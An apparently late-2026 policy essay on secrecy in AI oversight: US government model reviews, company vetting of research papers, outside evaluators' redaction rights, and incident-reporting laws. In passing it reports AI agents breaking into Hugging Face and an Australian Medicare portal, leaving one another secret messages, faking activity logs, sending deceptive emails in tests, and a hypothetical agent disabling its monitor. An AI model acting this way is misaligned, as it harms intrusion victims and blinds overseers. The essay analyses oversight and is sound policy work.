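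Officials finished the framework for reviewing models in early August and declined to publish it, although it was not classified. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it covers closed models (those whose developers do not release the weights) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. According to one of her sources, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the review, the government keeps the model in a secure environment, and even the company's employees may have only limited access to it.

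### Evaluations that the public stopped seeing

CAISI used to publish some of the findings from its tests of AI models, including a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI was also taking on more work that month, under new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. A week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

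This veto over texts was easy to exercise because the First Amendment does not protect an agency from its own government. Ted Budd, a US senator, asked the White House to reconsider, arguing that CAISI's published work helped other researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). He asked for publication "to the extent possible", which would still allow cuts.

The pause lasted longer than the 60 days the order gave agencies to build the framework. In November, CAISI was still not publishing its safety research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.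 Critics worry that officials could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the unit more money, which it needs because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Some of the unit's work still reaches the public through other organisations. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the unit, along with the results of about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models often recognised that a question could serve harmful purposes but answered it anyway. A private partner was able to publish this kind of capability result while the government's own reports remained unpublished.

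Britain's AI Security Institute, another source of public information, tests American models. In the summer it reported that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests, including sending deceptive emails. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

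An American official said the government made the request so that it could protect US systems before foreign partners got the models, and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, while the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both companies may have complied with the request, because it allowed sharing once the Americans had finished.

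The US administration's request concerned access to models, but it could also have delayed publication, because the British institute cannot publish findings about a model it has not tested. If the American review had been long, a model could have reached the public before the institute had anything to report. The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

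### The White House Accord and the NSA's reported vetoes

On 29 September Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four commitments:

- internal controls on models, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems;
- a team to check that these controls work;
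- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Trump called this "self-policing". The accord has no stated penalty, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. Under the accord, audit reports go to directors rather than the public, so an accident that an auditor criticises could remain known only to the company and the audit firm unless an incident-reporting law applies.

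The NSA may be exercising more control than any of these documents suggest. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes slows them down. According to the same article, the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei names no models, dates or sources, and "pulled back" could refer partly to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already publicly known. "Rejected" matters more, because if officials rejected a model that the public had never heard of, they also effectively vetoed the report that would have come with it, and outsiders could not question the reasons.

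VandeHei considers this "smart, proactive thinking". It may be, since the NSA has more relevant expertise than any other agency. But it is hard to reconcile with an executive order that disclaims mandatory preclearance, unless the companies agreed each time.

### How voluntary the requests are

A company can freely refuse a request only if it loses nothing important by refusing. Fenwick notes that the federal government is a large customer of many AI developers. The government can tell its agencies to stop buying from them, and it can also restrict their exports.

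All of this happened to Anthropic within a few months. The Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk in February 2026. In May a ban on government use of its products was in force, but the White House was looking for a way around it so that agencies could use Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Commerce sent its letter in June. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies for limiting how others use their technology. Just Security reports only speculation that the June letter singled out Anthropic for such reasons, and the warning about the models' safeguards could plausibly explain the letter instead.

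Competitors could see what might happen to them, whichever explanation was right. Two weeks after the letter, another developer, which Protect Democracy identifies as OpenAI, released new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The developer called this "the strongest path to broader availability", which sounds like a company seeking permission that the law did not require.

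The Supreme Court has ruled on requests of this kind. In the 1950s, a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court held that this was unconstitutional informal censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it unanimously confirmed that officials may try to persuade a company but may not use threats of government action to suppress speech.

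An AI company could use these cases if an official threatened to cancel its contracts unless it withheld a paper. But it would have to prove the threat and be willing to sue a customer that can also regulate it. The cases would help less with a request to delay a model's release, since courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech.

The reported requests therefore look voluntary in law but only partly so in practice. The companies may still have agreed with them. OpenAI and Anthropic had good reasons of their own to withhold an attack on encryption that people use every day, and some companies may prefer a confidential government review to a public law. Outsiders can't tell whether a company complied because it agreed or because it felt pressured. A documented refusal that brought no retaliation would be the best evidence that companies are free to refuse, but nobody has reported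 one, even in response to the NSA's request to pause cryptography research.

### The argument over secret rules

According to TechRadar, the White House argues that parts of the review have to stay secret and that national security tests may contain classified information. Semafor argues that the review mainly gives the government a head start in using new models for attack and defence, and that no government would want to advertise this. Secrecy also makes tests more reliable. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so a good test has to contain questions they have never seen.

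These are strong reasons to hide the questions and some of the results, but weaker reasons to hide who reviews a model, how long the review may take and how a company can challenge the outcome. Scale publicly described its DualChem benchmark while withholding test data, which shows that the two kinds of information can be treated separately.

The critics mostly accept this distinction. In a letter to Trump on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups conceded that the government might legitimately withhold some portions of the framework, but asked it to publish the standards, structure and requirements. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. Protect Democracy wants the framework's text, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified tests. Its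 reasons are that companies left out cannot know why and that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen.

Smaller developers complain that the large companies that attended the August briefing know the rules and their competitors do not. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do not know whether they may submit them for review. Nolan reports that some expect customers to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Others see an advantage in being left out, because they face fewer obstacles while catching up. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

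Protect Democracy sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people demand government records. Within two weeks the group had received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two people involved. The group said it would continue the case.

### Bills in Congress

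The main bill the critics cite is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal that Congress was still considering in late October. It would move oversight of the most advanced models into a civilian agency. Lori Trahan, one of its House sponsors, argues that people can see and question decisions there, rather than having them "buried inside the national security apparatus". According to Crowell & Moring, the bill includes internal risk management, stronger corporate governance and independent evaluation.

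The Remote Access Security Act, still pending when Mayer Brown wrote in June, would give Commerce the power over remote access that it claimed in its letter to Anthropic. The act would settle part of the legal dispute about models, but the exemption for published research would presumably remain. As supporters and the law firms describe the bills, neither would require a company to submit a paper to the government before publishing it.

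## How companies review their own researchers and outside evaluators

An AI company can stop its own researchers from publishing far more easily than a US agency can. The First Amendment restricts governments, not employers, and researchers normally agree in their contracts to keep what they learn at work confidential. The company therefore reads almost every paper before publication and can veto it. Outside evaluators also depend on the company's agreement, but since the summer of 2026 some of them have negotiated firmer rights to publish than the company's own staff.

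### Clearance inside the company

AI companies rarely publish their clearance rules, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents and former employees. Google's system in 2020 is the best documented. Researchers submitted drafts for internal approval before sending them to a conference or journal, and reviewers checked mainly for trade secrets and other confidential material. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said the company required two weeks for the review.

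Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added another round of review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis, China, Covid-19, the oil industry, systems that recommend web content, and sorting people by race, gender or politics. Google told its staff that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", so possible embarrassment to the company was an explicit reason for review.

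Managers could also step in at the end. Shortly before one paper on recommendation systems came out, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The authors then removed every reference to Google's products, including a mention of YouTube.

The most famous refusal concerned a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote it with Google colleagues and two linguists at the University of Washington. After they submitted it to a conference, managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said that reviewers had received the draft one day before the deadline and that it ignored research on making such models more efficient. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had checked his own papers only for sensitive material,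 never for coverage of the literature.

Gebru said she would stay only if Google told her who had objected and exactly what they had said. Google treated this as a resignation, while Gebru considers her departure a dismissal. The paper came out in March 2021 because the Washington authors did not need Google's permission. Most authors have no such co-authors, but they can revise the paper, remove their names, drop it or leave the company. Google offered no known way to appeal to an independent panel, which even the NSA's voluntary scheme of the 1980s had. In February 2021 the company promised staff a clearer process, with a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, and said most papers would need no extra vetting.

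Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, later tightened its rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Employees told the newspaper that DeepMind was reluctant to release papers that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models, and that it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. DeepMind said its changes preserved researchers' ability to publish.

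At OpenAI, the argument was about which subjects to study. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left in September, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was under pressure to act as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was itself bringing AI into the world. A spokesperson said OpenAI had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of the research.

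Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but it does not help outsiders much, because they cannot compare a draft with its published version if nobody wrote the draft. Mark Chen reportedly told staff not to work on code-breaking problems, which had the same effect for a better reason.

In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta had also introduced a further review for papers from FAIR, its long-standing research laboratory, and that this had upset researchers there. In 2026 the most visible disputes were again at OpenAI. thezvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that in one week in October the company dismissed three safety researchers and David Robinson resigned. Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch, blamed the company's safety culture. OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers because they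 had shared information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, colleagues who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a reason to say less. Some state laws protect employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but these laws do not give them a right to publish a paper.

### What outside evaluators have agreed to

Outside evaluators can bargain in a way that employees cannot, because they have their own reputations to protect and can turn down a job, but they still won few concessions in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required evaluators to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing anything, which gave the company a veto. The contracts also treated the evaluators' own results from unreleased models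 as OpenAI's confidential information. The terms were confidential too, so evaluators could not freely tell readers what they had signed.

OpenAI said that it reviewed the texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, that no payment depended on the results, and that it had cleared reports by several evaluators. Reviewing for accuracy gives a company much more room to object than reviewing for confidentiality. Most people can agree on whether a number is secret, but a company that dislikes an evaluator's interpretation may sincerely believe it is wrong. OpenAI also decided what went into its own system cards, the documents it issues at launch on a model's abilities and risks. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it included evaluators' findings "where possible and relevant".

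The terms began to change after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, worked inside OpenAI to examine how it monitors its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some of their earlier work, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They published on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended, by which time OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards. Such a delay is easy to justify, but the ban on disclosing cuts is harder to defend, because telling readers that a passage is missing need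 not reveal what was in it.

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with them, then set out principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would get time to fix problems before evaluators published and could request redactions.

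Anthropic made a more definite commitment on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that six METR staff would get employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic may not veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic set up this system voluntarily and presumably could end it.

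METR was then already working on a different assessment, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of the resulting report, includes the assessment's terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider power than "narrow redactions". METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended much on the redacted material. The assessment began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic's announcement, so it may have followed older terms.

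On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory; and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce and Apollo have published the most detail about their agreements.

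| Agreement | The company's power over the text | What the evaluator may tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts of 2025 | Written approval before publication | The terms themselves are confidential |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Redaction of sensitive information from a summary | Nothing about the redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information, but not of overall conclusions about risk | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
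| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Advance copy, requests for redaction, and no published results on models that OpenAI only uses internally | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Requests for redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

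Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists OpenAI's right to request redactions as one of two "important restrictions" on an otherwise independent report. If Transluce disagrees with a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce does not describe what happens if the committee sides with OpenAI. The right is probably stronger than the word "request" suggests, because an evaluator that published the passage anyway would risk a dispute over confidentiality and would hardly expect to be invited back.

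The rule on internal models is more restrictive than any redaction. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but can publish results only about released ones. The board committee will get the complete version, but the public may never get the findings on an unreleased model if OpenAI never releases it. Outsiders most need the results on unreleased models, because companies increasingly hold models that are much stronger than their public ones.

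Apollo's agreement, as thezvi quotes it in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. This protects OpenAI from a report based on an employee's mistaken remark, but it also lets the company decline to confirm a true one. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined, which gives the company at least a slight reason not to refuse.

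The other two agreements are harder to judge. OpenAI has agreed to let METR assess misbehaviour in its largest training run of one kind, and acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work, which seems fair, and a contractor reporting to its client does not need strong publication rights.

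### Control before anyone writes a report

A company has less need to cut a text if it controls what the authors can find out. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx adds that talking with employees helps evaluators notice what they have missed.

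Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that an investigation cannot be independent if the company has the final say on much of what it covers. Its example is the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had six days on site, over three visits, and so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Complete freedom to publish would not have made up for the lack of time.

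Boise State Public Radio also reports OpenAI's response that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers and formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon. Mikita Balesni, another dismissed researcher, described outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised.

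Both had just lost their jobs at OpenAI, but Transluce, which has no such quarrel with the company, also acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The new agreements are still a large improvement on the 2025 contracts because evaluators can now publicly describe the limits they work under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls permissions of this kind "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the deal. By 4 December, Apollo had used them to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too far for Apollo to answer its original questions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

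Evaluators can use at least one general standard. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for evaluations, and Transluce will describe its working conditions according to it. A common format would make it easier to see when one company allows evaluators less than another does. Without one, readers have to compare announcements that use different words for what may be the same power.

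### When a redaction changes the conclusion

On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of a section of Anthropic's risk report, in which the company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

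METR's best guess was still that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. The hidden examples therefore left the conclusion in place but changed the reasons for believing it. Those reasons matter because good monitoring may also keep a more capable model safe, whereas a low risk that depends on limited ability will not last as models improve. A careful reader who saw only the public version could easily have trusted the monitoring too much.

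Redactions can make a report much too favourable even if the company makes every cut in good faith. Suppose a report describes ten tests of a safeguard, which worked in six and failed in four. An account of a failure usually contains more that an attacker could use, so the company cuts all four failures for security reasons. Readers then see only the six successes. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's cuts had this effect, but readers of safety reports in general should expect legitimate redactions to remove bad news more often than good news.

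Redaction can also leave a conclusion in place but remove the analysis readers need to check it. METR studied AI research at Anthropic and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It also found no significant bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next year. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

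METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, but readers without that information can't revise their views in the same way. In the uncutnews.ch text, METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is about as much as an evaluator can do through disclosure alone, which is not very much for such an important question.

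A report can omit evidence without any visible redaction. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic report of February 2026. But the Anthropic report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the company had only summarised, and METR did not review whether it was right to leave the details out. An author who expects a redaction can write around the sensitive material, so that the text looks complete to readers. Evaluators who promise to disclose every cut should also ask about these omissions.

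METR has tried several ways to limit the damage. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews, and tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report itself. Under this procedure, a company can still withhold a damaging fact, but it cannot edit the conclusions METR draws from the other facts.

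An evaluator can also refuse to endorse a claim that the available evidence does not support. METR (2026) did this in May, writing of Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had solicited outside reviews of its risk reports, and METR was able to publish this one, which is fairly good evidence that the company does not use its control over non-public information to prevent criticism.

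### Telling a secret from an embarrassment

A company has good reasons to cut some passages. Instructions for bypassing a safeguard would help attackers until the company fixes it, and some would still help them afterwards. Details of training methods are valuable to competitors. Transcripts may contain customers' private conversations. Companies also worry that evaluators could pass secrets to rivals, and hackers target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

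Protecting a company's reputation is not a good reason to redact an outside evaluation, because the evaluation is useful only if it can embarrass the company. Apollo's agreement rules out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. The word "simply" makes this rule hard to apply when a finding is also commercially sensitive. For example, a chart of how quickly a company's models are improving could help a rival plan its research and could also alarm the public. Anthropic said its cuts to METR's study were meant to remove confidential information that might help other AI developers. That is believable, especially since Anthropic allowed METR to publish an alarming conclusion. But an executive who wanted to hide such a chart to protect the company's image could give the same reason.

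The company knows why it removed a passage, but readers have little reason to take its word for it. The evaluator has read the missing passage and can usually recognise a security risk or a customer's name. It is less able to judge how useful a technical detail would be to a competitor, and it needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. Transluce's arrangement is useful because a board committee can compare the full text with the cuts and demand an explanation from executives, but the committee's members have a duty to the organisation whose reputation is at stake. A government unit such as CAISI could judge the cuts more independently, but the administration has stopped it from publishing even its own evaluations.

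Companies could make the evaluator's job easier by giving a reason for every cut. When a US agency blacks out part of a record under the Freedom of Information Act, it has to mark the legal exemption it is using. If an AI company did the same, an evaluator could confirm that a passage marked "security" contained something dangerous, or tell readers that it disagreed. If a passage was marked "trade secret", the evaluator could at least ask the company to give a range instead of an exact figure, or to publish the passage a year later, when competitors would have less use for it.

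## Incident reports: deadlines, confidentiality and who reads first

When a company's own model has broken into someone else's computers, the company is more likely to disclose too little, months late, than to publish too much too soon, as it might with a new attack on a cipher. The company holds the logs, decides whether anything worth reporting has happened, and often knows about it before the victim does. An authority that reads incident reports first therefore helps the public mainly by making companies write them, passing them on to the people affected, and checking them against the evidence. New state laws in the US require reports for a few rare events but do little to ensure that the people affected receive them or that anyone checks them.

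### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must report any "critical safety incident", which can be one of four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
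- A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm. The law reserves this term for single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

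Only the last of these can happen without death, injury or more than $1 billion of damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version of the Illinois law, use the same definition. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU AI Act instead defines a "serious incident" by its harm, as one in which an AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice for these models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets the deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity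 breaches to the list.

| Law | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Public-records requests | What the public finally gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt | Anonymised, combined information in a yearly report to the legislature and governor, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the company concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt | The same, from 2028 |
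| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General | Exempt | The same, from 2029 in the May text |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No blanket exemption, but officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | No required publication |

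All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the company must then tell the appropriate police or safety agency. Illinois Senate Democrats confirm the deadlines and recipients in the signed Illinois law, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists an exemption from freedom-of-information requests.

Suppose an AI agent doing routine programming at a large company switches off the software that monitors it and falsifies a log to hide this. Engineers find out on 10 March 2027 and conclude that the model is considerably more dangerous than they had thought. The company must report the incident to New York and Illinois by 13 March and to California by 25 March. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. If the engineers learn more, the company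 may amend the report but does not have to. Officials review it and can pass it to other parts of government. In January 2028 the case appears, without the company's name, in the yearly reports of California and New York, provided officials have reviewed it by then.

The EU rules might not require any report of this incident, because it harmed nobody. If the agent had instead broken into a hospital's computers without deceiving its developer, the EU code would probably call for a first report within five days, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The state laws would not require a report of that break-in unless it injured someone or caused enormous damage. They are better than the EU code at catching warning signs inside a company, but worse at catching harm to outsiders.

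If a developer's model attacks an organisation, none of the state reporting rules requires the developer to tell that organisation. The authority that receives a report may pass it to other government bodies, but a private victim could remain unaware of it.

### Checking what the company tells the public

None of these laws lets an authority review a company's public account of an incident before it is published. The company can publish its account the same day or not at all. This avoids the constitutional problems a US agency would face if it tried to approve the text in advance, but it leaves the public with whatever the company chooses to publish.

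The state laws do provide a check afterwards. They forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California and $3 million for repeated violations in New York. An attorney general who had the confidential report could compare it with the public one. But most break-ins produce no confidential report, and a misleading statement about an ordinary break-in may not concern catastrophic risk.

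Illinois may go slightly further. Under the May text, independent auditors check each large developer every year for compliance with the section that contains the ban on misleading statements. They could presumably look at what the company had said about its risks during the year. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditors would not necessarily check whether the company had reported every incident it should have.

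When a company redacts a document that the laws require, such as a safety framework, it must describe the type of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Extending this rule to incident accounts would be easy. New York could do something similar without a new law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, the state's office may add "reporting or publication requirements", including for information after an incident.

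*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks. Events in the summer of 2026 had already shown that the law's definition would produce little information.

### The hack that California did not need to hear about

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first large test of SB 53, but the law did not apply to it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

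Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could have applied. The law excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not willingness to deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In late August, after Snow had spoken, outside investigators reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

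A lawyer for the state could therefore argue that the clause covered at least part of what happened. OpenAI could reply that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That is a matter of judgement, and California's difficulty is that the company makes it first, with information the state lacks. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

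No law required a report, so the public account came first from Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that it had detected and stopped an intrusion, and then from OpenAI and the investigators it let in. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly given what it knew and when it knew it. An incident authority would normally examine this. The investigators could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May.

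State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's leaders had opposed it, but on 22 August 2026 the company asked the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for attempts to get past other organisations' security, and to strengthen their own security throughout development.

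Every deadline in these laws starts when the company discovers or concludes something, so a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. More monitoring would help, but it would not by itself add break-ins like this one to the list of incidents a company must report.

### Three months to tell Australia

At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

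Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in parliament at a senator's request. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after discovering it. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the break-in and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts".

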